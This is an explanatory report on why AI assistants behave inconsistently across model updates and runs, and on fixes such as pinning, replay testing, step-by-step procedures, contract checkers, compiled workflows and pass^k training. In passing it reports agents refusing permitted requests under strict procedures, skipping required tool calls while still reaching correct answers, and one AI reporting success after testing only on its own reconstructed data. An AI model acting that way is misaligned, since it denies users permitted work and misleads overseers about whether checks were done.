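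*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two updates of small open models by asking 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. It did reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent, with lower scores in physics and higher scores in law, economics and psychology. A comparison of single runs missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found weren't reliable. The single runs used temperature zero and the repeated runs used 0.7, which may explain part of the mismatch.

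### Updates that break what people have learned

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure how far an update preserves the successes that users have come to rely on. Their compatibility score is

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

In the invoice example, C is 86/90, or 0.96. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

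*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes a test of the effect on people, using the assembly-line game described earlier and its simulated adviser, Marvin. Workers played 150 rounds, and after round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For one group, Marvin still made mistakes on the same kind of object, but less often. For another, it made mistakes on only a subset of that kind, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the third group, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right.

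Workers in the third group earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Compatible updates raised earnings. Performance in the game stabilised after a while, but a bookkeeper who runs a task once a week would take much longer to adjust.

Ordinary retraining does not guarantee that a model will stay correct where it was correct before. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate, but it kept only 40 to 76 percent of the first version's correct predictions, depending on the task and method.

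### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of a deployed assistant, made such changes widely known. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 500 prime and 500 non-prime numbers and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

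The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had tested only primes. A model that calls every number composite would score zero on that test and 100 percent on a test of composites. The later, balanced test supports their point. The June GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite, so it was right on about 2 percent of the primes and nearly all the composites. Its accuracy depended mostly on the mix of primes and composites, and is weak evidence of whether it had lost any mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the study counted some working code as a failure because the June version had put formatting marks around it.

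A user's routine can break even if the new model is as capable as the old one. One prompt told GPT-4 to work step by step. In March it did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June it skipped the steps and its answers averaged 4. A change in formatting marks can also break a routine if the user's software runs the model's code automatically.

### What later studies found

Newer models show the same pattern to very different degrees. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a text answers a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, 28.0 percent of the grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all grades.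 GPT-4o Mini had graded 56 to 60 percent correctly, so about half of its correct grades became wrong.

Only 2.3 percent of grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which were released three weeks apart. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini tests three times and got almost the same overall accuracy. But changes in individual grades can cancel out in an average, so some of the 2.3 percent may be noise.

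More detailed instructions had mixed effects. With a longer grading scheme made up of separate questions, flips between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8 to 11.5 percent, while flips between the two GPT models fell from 28.0 to 11.5 percent.

Changes in format are easier to overlook because many tests score only the answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude models on programming tasks. Some added explanations to an answer that was supposed to contain only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. One model's code passed all tests one day and failed a test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the provider's servers was the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

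### How long a fixed version lasts

A developer can avoid unplanned changes by pinning the model, which means requesting an exact version instead of a name such as "gemini-flash-latest". Google pointed that name at a new model in January 2026 and again in May. But pinning only postpones the change, because providers retire old versions.

| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens afterwards | Recent example |
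|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, about 2 weeks for previews | Requests stop working | GPT-5: notice June 11, 2026, shutdown December 11 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice November 23, 2026, retirement January 22, 2027 |
| Google, Gemini API | Varies by model | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released August 13, 2026, replaced October 8 |

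OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic gives each active model an earliest expected retirement date, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is November 9, 2027. Google applies different rules to Gemini models sold through its cloud business, where requests to a retired model typically return an error, according to a May 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *model versions*.

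If a request for a replaced model returns an error, the invoice run stops and the bookkeeper notices. If the provider reroutes the request automatically, the run continues with a model she hasn't tested. On October 8, eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, Google began routing requests for it to 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google announced more automatic routing on December 1. For payments that can wait a day, an error is safer. If the provider's response includes the name of the model that produced it, the software should log that name and raise an alarm when it changes.

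*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a guide to using AI in industrial plants, recommends pinning the model and logging its name with every decision. It also recommends treating the output format as a contract, because a broken format is more likely than worse reasoning and easier for software to detect.

The tools may change along with the model. In September 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that edits files by replacing selected lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Most of the tool names also changed, and the old version shut down 18 days later. A monitor that compares tool names would have reported a deviation from the routine at nearly every step, so a tester has to match old names to new ones before comparing runs.

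### Replaying stored work

The bookkeeper can test a new model on old invoices before she switches. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which the new model does the reasoning but receives the tool results recorded in the original run, so the replay doesn't touch the live ledger or the bank. The software then compares the two models' observations, inferences and final decisions.

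Recorded results cover only the steps the old model took. If the old model searched by invoice number and the new one searches by supplier name, the record won't contain the results of the new search. The tester then needs a working copy of the ledger from that week, as in the general test described earlier.

Developers can also replay only part of a run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a method that runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the record, so a developer can check whether a fix would have prevented a past failure. When the researchers replayed six recorded failures entirely from the record, each came out identical in 20 repetitions. That test made no model calls, so it shows that the recording works but does not measure how consistent a model is.

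A new model will word its reports differently, so the comparison should look for broken requirements rather than changed wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures after each change. For the invoices, each stored case needs to include the correct decision and the checks that must come before it. If the new model fails 4 percent of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 56 percent chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of 74 has a 95 percent chance.

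### Running both models side by side

Old invoices may not resemble next month's, so the bookkeeper can also run both models on the same new invoices. The old model keeps drafting the payments while the new one works on a copy. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. The bookkeeper needs to closely check only the invoices where the models disagree, though this won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

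The notice period limits how much she can learn this way. Sixty days include about eight Fridays, and a fault that affects 5 percent of runs has a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once in eight runs. Six months include 26 Fridays, which raises the chance to 74 percent. She can gain time by starting when the new model comes out rather than waiting for the notice.

A developer could also keep both models and send risky cases to the old one, but those cases are hard to identify. Sheng and Lu tested six updates of small open models for signs that a case would flip, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities of words. No sign worked best for every task and update. In three examples, they then sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. Only one example showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three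 problems. The arrangement also lasts only until the developer retires the old model.

### Training a model to keep the old one's successes

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right

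When λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. In the experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a much larger loss.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses a similar penalty for image classifiers. The penalty measures how far the new model's output is from a target, such as the old model's output, and can weight each training case by whether the old model got it right. Among equally accurate models, training then favours those with fewer negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

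Apple's *MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models. It trains a compatibility adapter, a small add-on to the new model for one task, to reduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut the negative flip rate from 10.3 to 6.1 percent. Across the tests, the new models kept most of their gains. The adapter helped most where the two models were about equally accurate, which is also where flips were most common.

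*RAGFlip* (2026) cites another method, from Schumann and colleagues, that reduces flips by weight interpolation, which blends the internal numbers of two models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the lead that a classifier gives to its established categories, but warns that the classifier may then learn new categories less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many correct answers a model may withhold when it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

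These methods preserve an assistant's answers, but not necessarily the steps that lead to them. Most users can't apply these methods, because doing so requires training the model. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers train their own versions of its models, and no customer will be able to start a new training job there after January 6, 2027.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) come closer to preserving behaviour itself, but for control tasks such as making a simulated cheetah run, not for assistants. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores for its actions, and two training runs with the same settings can produce programs that move quite differently. The researchers make the program choose more randomly where its estimates of an action's value are uncertain, which keeps separate runs from settling early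 on different behaviours. Across 18 tasks, this reduced the difference between the resulting programs by up to a factor of 100, with similar final scores and somewhat slower learning.

The measure compares the probabilities of actions, so it treats two programs that choose at random between the same two methods as identical, even though a bookkeeper would still see the method change from week to week.

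### Keeping the old errors

A new model that copied the old one perfectly would have no negative flips, but it would also repeat all ten of the old model's errors. Bansal and colleagues note this problem with a penalty that applies wherever the new model differs from the old one. They also tried a penalty that applies only where the old model was right, but using it requires knowing the right answers.

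Stored invoices have the same problem, because the bookkeeper may have approved mistakes. Suppose the agent that passed over the procurement flag on the $45,000 invoice gets a new model and now stops at the flag. A tester who treats the old run as correct will count this improvement as a failure. Somebody who knows the current rules should therefore review the stored decisions and correct the wrong ones before the comparison.

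Even when a task has correct answers, a developer may have to choose between fewer errors and familiar ones. Suppose a compatible version of the new model gets 91 of 100 invoices right with no negative flips (errors on invoices the old model got right), while the ordinary version gets 93 right with four negative flips. If the bookkeeper checks only the kinds of invoice that used to fail, she catches all nine of the compatible version's errors but misses four of the ordinary version's seven. Once she learns where the ordinary version fails, it is the better choice because it leaves her fewer errors to correct.

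## Can written procedures and fixed workflows make an assistant repeat itself?

The bookkeeper can't retrain the model, but she can write clearer instructions, and a developer can change the software around the model. These changes range from rewording one line to replacing most of the assistant with an ordinary program. Stricter methods generally leave fewer decisions to the model.

| Method | What it fixes | What the model still decides |
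|---|---|---|
| Clearer request | The meaning of particular instructions | How to do everything else |
| Written procedure in the prompt | The steps and their order, if the model follows them | Whether and how to follow each step |
| Stored skill or remembered workflow | A method that worked before, if the model uses it | When the method applies, and how to adapt it |
| One step at a time | The order in which the model sees the steps | How to do the current step |
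| Checker | Which actions must come before others | Everything the rules don't mention |
| Ordinary code | Steps, order and calculations | A few judgement calls |

### Finding the gap in an instruction

Running a task several times can show which instruction to rewrite. Step 5 of the invoice routine is to flag every invoice that differs from its order by more than 1 percent. Suppose the firm ordered a desk for €1,000 and a lamp for €100, and the supplier charges €1,000 and €105. The lamp's price is 5 percent too high, but the total is only 0.45 percent too high, so the assistant might flag the invoice in a run where it compares item prices and pass it in a run where it compares totals.

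The bookkeeper runs that Friday's work ten times on a copy of the ledger. The runs agree on every other invoice, but six flag this one and four don't. According to the logs, all ten made the same searches and compared the same lines. Six then applied the 1 percent limit to each line, and four applied it to the total. The instruction never said which to use, so she rewrites it:

- **Before:** "Flag every invoice that differs from its order by more than 1 percent."
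- **After:** "Flag an invoice if the price or quantity on any line is more than 1 percent above or below the order, even if the totals match."

She then runs the task ten more times. If the assistant still had a 60 percent chance of flagging the invoice on each run, it would flag it in all ten runs only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰), so ten flags out of ten would be good evidence that the new wording worked.

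*LLM Flip-Flops* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the description of a talk by Dianhuan Lin of the software company Datadog, recommends using disagreement this way. Lin expects disagreement to cluster where evidence is incomplete or policies are ambiguous, though the description gives no measurements. Runs can also disagree because a scan is hard to read, and then new wording won't help. If all ten runs had applied the limit to the total, they would have agreed and the gap would have stayed hidden. The bookkeeper should therefore also work out the right answer for a few invoices herself.

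### A written procedure in the prompt

Many organisations already have standard operating procedures (SOPs), written instructions for recurring work. These often rely on things that staff know and a model doesn't. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a university clinic's procedure that requires staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps but doesn't explain how to verify it or why to do it twice.

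SOP-Bench tests whether agents can carry out such procedures. For the first version, a language model drafted procedures in ten fields, such as patient intake and aircraft inspection, and human experts checked them. Two types of agent completed 27 and 48 percent of the tasks. The benchmark has since grown to more than 2,000 tasks in 14 fields. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) describes its procedures as written by experts and cites newer scores of 72.4 percent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the paper's own tests in mid-2026, the open model Kimi K2.5 got about 88 percent right, but those tests used improved procedures and covered only 12 of the 14 fields.

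When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures this way, another open model, DeepSeek V3.2, went from 61 to 83 percent correct. Adding words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" did almost nothing by itself. The effective version also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and spelled out unusual cases. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, because the researchers had corrected the procedures using tasks from the same set they tested on.

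The clearer procedures also made it easier for the model to guess the answer without doing the work. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that came from runs with fewer than half of the expected tools rose from 0.3 to 5.1 percent. When the task was checking the identity of business customers, such runs produced 31 to 49 percent of the correct answers of the four models tested. An invoice assistant that skipped steps this way could produce the right payments without searching for duplicates.

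*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for skipped steps. Its software turns a manual into tasks with checks on the tool calls, such as "look up the stock before assigning someone to collect the item". A language model writes the checks and, separately, a formal model of what the manual allows. A logic solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 actions on which the checks and the formal model disagree, and the software uses these conflicts to repair both. The process produced 285 tasks in six fields.

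Anand and colleagues ran six models on every task five times, and none followed the procedures at a very high rate. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the model had left out a necessary tool call. Weaker models tended to make changes before looking anything up. Giving a model a written procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do every step.

### Skills and remembered workflows

A skill is a stored set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full text if it decides the skill is relevant. An assistant can therefore fail to use a skill because it never opened the full text.

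*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) measured whether skills make runs more alike, using 120 data analysis tasks of 12 types, such as "if visits fell by more than 10 percent, plot them". An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 first did each task three times without a skill. A stronger model then wrote a skill for each type based on the best run, and the agent did each task three more times with the skill. The researchers also had the procedures converted into programs that call a model only where necessary.

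| | Agent alone | Agent with a skill | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool calls as in the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Same outcome as in the first run | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |

On these short tasks, the skills removed most of the variation. They helped far less when the researchers combined several tasks in one request and gave the agent all the relevant skills. With ten tasks in a request, the agent repeated its first outcome in only 10 percent of cases. It seemed to mix up the skills, adding charts nobody had asked for and leaving out others. A bookkeeper might therefore do better to delegate invoices, expenses and reminders in separate requests than all in one.

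A skill can also preserve a mistake. One type of task asked for percentage growth, but the skill was based on a run that had compared sums. That run happened to get the right answer, so the grader accepted it and the skill kept the method. With the skill, the agent got 67 percent of those tasks right, compared with 87 percent without it. Someone who knows the task should read a skill before the assistant uses it, even if it comes from a successful run.

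Memories that an agent keeps updating can instead make its results vary more. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that save workflows or lessons after each task and use them in later ones. Each system ran three times through 12 groups of web tasks, and the paper compared how much success rates varied with and without memory. Variation rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2, though three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. A plausible reason for the increase is that a chance difference in an early task changes what the agent saves, which then affects every later task.

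Average success hardly improved. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, one system gained 1.5 percentage points and the other lost 0.7 when the tasks were in their original order. The gain could be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, both systems often did worse than an agent with no memory. Some saved lessons were useless, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. To keep out such lessons, the bookkeeper could let the assistant propose changes to its notes but approve each one herself.

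Other studies report only average success, which can rise without the runs becoming more alike. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025), a memory of earlier web tasks raised success from 74.5 to 79.0 percent and cut the average number of steps from 25.2 to 20.2. The paper suggests that the memory suppresses random variation, but the averages don't show that. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 53 percent of checks without a skill, 74 percent with a skill that contained inconsistencies, and 88 percent after the inconsistencies were fixed. None of these studies measured whether stored instructions keep an assistant's steps the same over months of real work.

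### One step at a time

Software can give the model one step, wait for it to report the result, and then release the next, instead of putting the whole procedure in the prompt. Schabert and Peters compared the two approaches in 15,475 trials with four open models. They used the same procedures for both, so the main difference was how much the model could see at once.

| Model | Runs that used at least half the expected tools | Runs on the most common path | Change in correct answers |
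|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 points |

The models skipped the procedure less often, but the three larger ones also gave fewer correct answers. Ministral's small gain could be due to chance. Some of the losses came from removing shortcuts that had led to right answers. A firm that needs the checks done may accept those losses. Others came from procedures with many branches, where choosing the right step depends on information about later steps. In video classification, the share of runs that were correct and used enough of the expected tools fell by 21.6 percentage points.

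Repeatability improved unevenly. The share of runs on the most common path rose clearly only for DeepSeek and GLM, and Ministral took a larger number of distinct paths than before. Some of the variation was legitimate because each run was a different case. On procedures without branches, the larger models came close to doing the same thing every time. For example, GLM went from six paths to one on a procedure about dangerous goods.

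The results also depend on how strict the standard is. Requiring at least half the expected tools is lenient, and when Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used all of them, GLM and Kimi did slightly worse with step-by-step release. The measure also doesn't account for the order of tool use or whether the model used the results. Step-by-step release cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much because the software sent the growing conversation back to the model at every step.

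A record of each step makes faults in the procedure easier to find. In a customer service pilot, giving the model one step at a time did 14 points worse than giving it the full prompt. The records showed that the model was checking whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. After an AI tool swapped the two checks, the gap shrank to 4 points. But a model can't detect such a mistake without access to the later steps. Schabert and Peters warn that a poor procedure leads to "consistent but wrong execution".

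### Blocking actions that come too early

A checker is a separate program that compares each tool call with a set of rules before the call runs. The model can still see the whole procedure and choose its own route, as long as it doesn't break a rule.

*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for agents with skills. The checker works out from the skill which steps depend on others, rejects an action if an earlier step is missing, and doesn't let the agent finish until all required steps are done. The researchers tested it with 15 skills and four combinations of agent and model, running 30 new requests per skill five times. Average success rose from 62.6 to 77.7 percent, and the standard deviation of the success rate between repeats fell by 41 percent. Some of that fall came from skills that reached 100 percent success and so had no variation left. The figure doesn't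 measure whether the agents took the same steps.

The checker also gave agents advice based on earlier runs, at the step where the advice applied. This worked better than putting all the advice in the prompt at the start, and variation between repeats was 27 percent lower. An assistant may therefore benefit from a reminder at the right moment even if it already has the full procedure.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use formal rules called contracts, which state what the agent must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. For the invoices, a contract could be "no draft for an invoice until a ledger search for that invoice has returned". The software turns this into a machine with two states, "not searched" and "searched". Each invoice starts as "not searched", and the software blocks any draft for it until a completed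 search moves it to "searched". No language model takes part in the check, so the same actions always get the same verdict.

The researchers tested contracts on an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used customer service tasks in seven fields from SOPBench, a benchmark unrelated to Amazon's SOP-Bench. The rules allowed some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
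|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in its prompt, the model also refused many requests that the rules allowed, so its completion of permitted tasks fell from 87 percent for those with the fewest rules to 18 percent for those with ten or more. With contracts, completion stayed at 77 percent or higher. Scores within a field also varied less with contracts, by at most 0.4 points across three repeats, compared with 2 to 4 points for the methods that relied on a model's judgement.

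The benchmark suits contracts well because it supplies the rules for each task in a structured form. A bookkeeper's notes would first need translating into that form, and a mistake in the translation would affect every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may refuse fewer permitted requests. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the system builds on.

A contract can ensure that the assistant searches before it drafts, but not that it draws the right conclusion from the results. It also lets the assistant read the invoices in any order and choose the report's wording. This may be a good compromise for the invoices, because the rules enforce the most important checks without prescribing everything else.

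### Turning the stable part into code

The strictest method is to write an ordinary program for the routine and call a model only for steps that need judgement. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into three kinds. Code does the calculations and tool calls, while a model makes choices from a fixed list and writes text when a list won't work. In the invoice task, code could search the ledger, compare amounts and draft payments. A model could decide whether "copier paper" on the invoice is the "A4 paper" on the order, and write the report.

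The researchers had an AI agent write such programs from records of successful runs. They used three everyday tasks, such as moving an alarm and switching off the others, and tested the programs on 30 new cases. The programs solved all 30, while the original agent solved 29. A typical program run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent, and cost 98 times less.

Like a written rule, a program has to be used often enough to justify creating it. In the tests, a program took 31 to 50 runs to recover its cost, which is most of a year for a weekly task. But each program cost only 6 to 13 cents to build, so a bookkeeper would hardly notice the saving. The better reason to use a program is that she or a developer can review it once and know which steps it will take.

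One past run is rarely enough to write a good program, because it doesn't show what can change. With a single example, the program for alarms solved 4 of 10 new cases and the one for removing old songs from a music library solved 2. With three examples, each solved all 10. The new cases had different data but no new kinds of request, so three examples might not be enough for a more varied task. If none of the example Fridays included a credit note, the program might treat the first credit note it receives as an invoice.

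Conversion also moves some of the variation to when the AI writes the program. García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated the process with the same examples and got programs of 13 to 20 steps, though all passed the tests. The firm should therefore keep one reviewed program instead of generating a new one every week. Someone should also test it against a copy of the real system. In an early experiment, the AI ran its program on its own reconstruction of the data it had seen and reported that everything worked.

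The programs in Sabouri and colleagues' study made the same tool calls in every run, and only the wording of their replies varied. They also solved all 108 new cases of the same types. The AI that wrote them had instructions to plan first, and it corrected the mistaken use of sums that the skill had preserved. Programs written from an earlier, simpler set of instructions failed on reworded requests and unusual cases, so converting a routine to code doesn't by itself make it correct.

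### Cases nobody planned for

A fixed workflow can go wrong when a case fits none of its branches. Suppose a program has a model classify each document as an invoice or a credit note, and a supplier sends a pro forma invoice, which looks like an invoice but isn't a request for payment. The model will probably choose "invoice", and the program will draft a payment. A more flexible assistant might have noticed that the document fit neither category.

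The usual solution is to add an exit, such as a third option, "neither", that the model can choose. The program then leaves the document out of the drafts and sends it to the bookkeeper with the reason. García-Carrasco and colleagues include such an option in their design for the alarm task, for requests that match none of the alarms. Xiao and colleagues let a contract send a blocked action to a person. They also describe a message that names the next step, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund. Even so, the agent sometimes gave up after a block when it was allowed to try again, which lowered completion of permitted healthcare tasks from 90 to 83 percent.

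A program can also hand an unusual case back to an AI agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a system, PreAct, that does this when the screen doesn't match the program's expected state. This saves the bookkeeper time, but the unusual cases get the least predictable treatment. Handing the case to an agent is reasonable when a website has moved a button, but a payment that doesn't fit the rules should go to a person.

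An exit works only if the program recognises that a case doesn't fit. An invoice from a supplier that went bankrupt last week may look normal and go through the usual steps. Exits can also send the bookkeeper too many cases. If she gets 12 invoices a week and 5 percent need her decision, she will see about one every two weeks, but at 30 percent she will see three or four a week, which adds to the risk of approval fatigue.

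Neither García-Carrasco and colleagues nor Sabouri and colleagues tested their programs on cases outside the routine, so their perfect scores don't show how well an exit for such cases works. The bookkeeper can test hers by adding a few documents that don't belong, such as a pro forma invoice or another firm's bill, and counting how many reach her.

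## Which training methods make an assistant's behaviour more repeatable?

Written procedures and checkers limit the effects of a model's variation without changing the model. A company that can train the model may be able to reduce the variation directly. Standard reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent, rewards good results but does not directly reward reaching them the same way each time.

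### Why rewarding success doesn't favour one route

Suppose an assistant can match invoices to orders by starting from either one, both routes always work, and each correct run earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 1 whether the assistant always uses the same route or uses each half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the ordinary objective as the average probability of a correct answer, which is 100 percent in both cases, so this objective doesn't favour using the same route each time.

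Many of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model does the same task several times, and the software compares the reward of each run, r, with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes runs that score above their group's average more likely and runs that score below it less likely. If all eight runs in a group succeed, they all get the same score, so training on that group changes nothing, even if each run did the task differently.

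Training can still narrow an assistant's behaviour as a side effect. Suppose an assistant takes route A in 50 percent of runs, route B in 30 percent, and fails in the other 20 percent. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each route's score changes in proportion to the route's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 for route A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06 for route B. Route A gains more only because the assistant already uses it more. Once the failures disappear, both changes fall to zero and the split between the routes stops changing. Nobody chose the dominant route, and another round of training could favour a different one.

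In a student project at Stanford, Yang and Hansen trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with several right answers, and repeated attempts often produced the same correct equation. But training doesn't always narrow a model's answers in this way. In *StoreBench* (2026), which trains agents to do commercial work, the average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.61 during one training run, while entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices, rose from 0.2 to between 1.0 and 1.9. The researchers adjusted the reward and other settings by hand during the run, so another run might have gone differently.

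### Rewarding one success or a full set

A developer can also change what counts as success. Pass@k rewards at least one success in k runs, and pass^k rewards only k successes out of k. The derivative of each with respect to p, the success rate of a single run, shows how strongly training would push to improve a task:

pass@k: k(1 − p)^(k−1)

pass^k: kp^(k−1)

For ordinary reward, the derivative is always 1. The table compares the three for groups of eight runs.

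| Success rate of one run | Ordinary reward | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.000000006 | 5.6 |

At a success rate of 95 percent, pass@8 is already almost exactly 1, so raising the rate to 96 percent would barely change it, but would lift pass^8 from 66 to 72 percent. Compared with ordinary reward, pass^8 puts more weight on tasks with success rates above 74 percent, and pass@8 puts more weight on tasks with success rates below 26 percent.

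Research has mainly tried to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, because in mathematics and programming a checker can often pick out the right answer. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, train directly on pass@k. They argue that once a model reliably finds a right answer within k attempts, making that answer more likely uses up probability that could go towards exploring alternatives. For an assistant that pays suppliers, every run counts, so making the right answer more likely matters more than exploring alternatives.

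Training on pass@k can make single runs less successful. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to all tasks sharing the same model, so an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Suppose an assistant succeeds 90 percent of the time on two tasks and 10 percent on a third, and an update raises the third to 13 percent but lowers the other two to 88 percent. Average success falls by a third of a point, but average pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, rises by 3.4 points, so training on pass@8 would favour the update. Average pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, falls by 4.7 points.

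*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in experiments. Training for the best of four answers instead of the best of two made single answers to mathematics problems less accurate but raised the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts. By the same reasoning, training on pass^k could make an assistant more reliable at tasks it mostly gets right but worse at hard ones.

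Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a model directly on pass^k. Abichandani and colleagues note that researchers use it to report consistency rather than enforce it. *CARM* (2026), a paper on a new training method, likewise uses success in all k attempts only as a test of repeatability. The mathematics isn't the obstacle. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general way to train on a score computed from k samples, and pass^k is such a score. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use to estimate the pass@k weight also has a counterpart for pass^k. If c of n runs succeed, each success gets the weight

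k × C(c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

With 16 runs and k = 8, the weight is 4.3 after 15 successes, 0.4 after 12 and 0.001 after 8. An assistant that fails half the time would therefore learn almost nothing. A developer might use ordinary reward until the assistant mostly succeeds at a task, then switch to pass^k.

Risk-averse training, which gives extra weight to a model's worst responses, is the closest tested method to training for procedural consistency. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), models trained this way varied less in the quality of their responses to the same prompt than models trained to maximise average quality.

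Training on pass^k would still not give the bookkeeper a stable routine, because an assistant that alternates between two routes that always succeed already has a pass^k of 1. A better reason to train on the route itself is that straying from it may cause failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that agents often fail at tasks they can do because they stray from the usual route, and that small errors in choosing tools add up over a run.

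### Training over many steps

Agents can be trained on whole runs as well as on single answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on whole runs mainly helped agents recover from mistakes, not make fewer of them.

The researchers stopped runs partway through and had the model choose its next action 16 times from the same point, before and after training. They could score single actions in two kinds of task, a grid game and a programming test. The trained model's choices were better than the untrained model's at only 42.8 percent of the points in the game and 46.8 percent in programming. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the choice, those figures rose to 65.7 percent and 67.3 percent. When the models continued from the same errors in the game, the trained one finished successfully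 51.3 percent of the time and the untrained one 38.6 percent.

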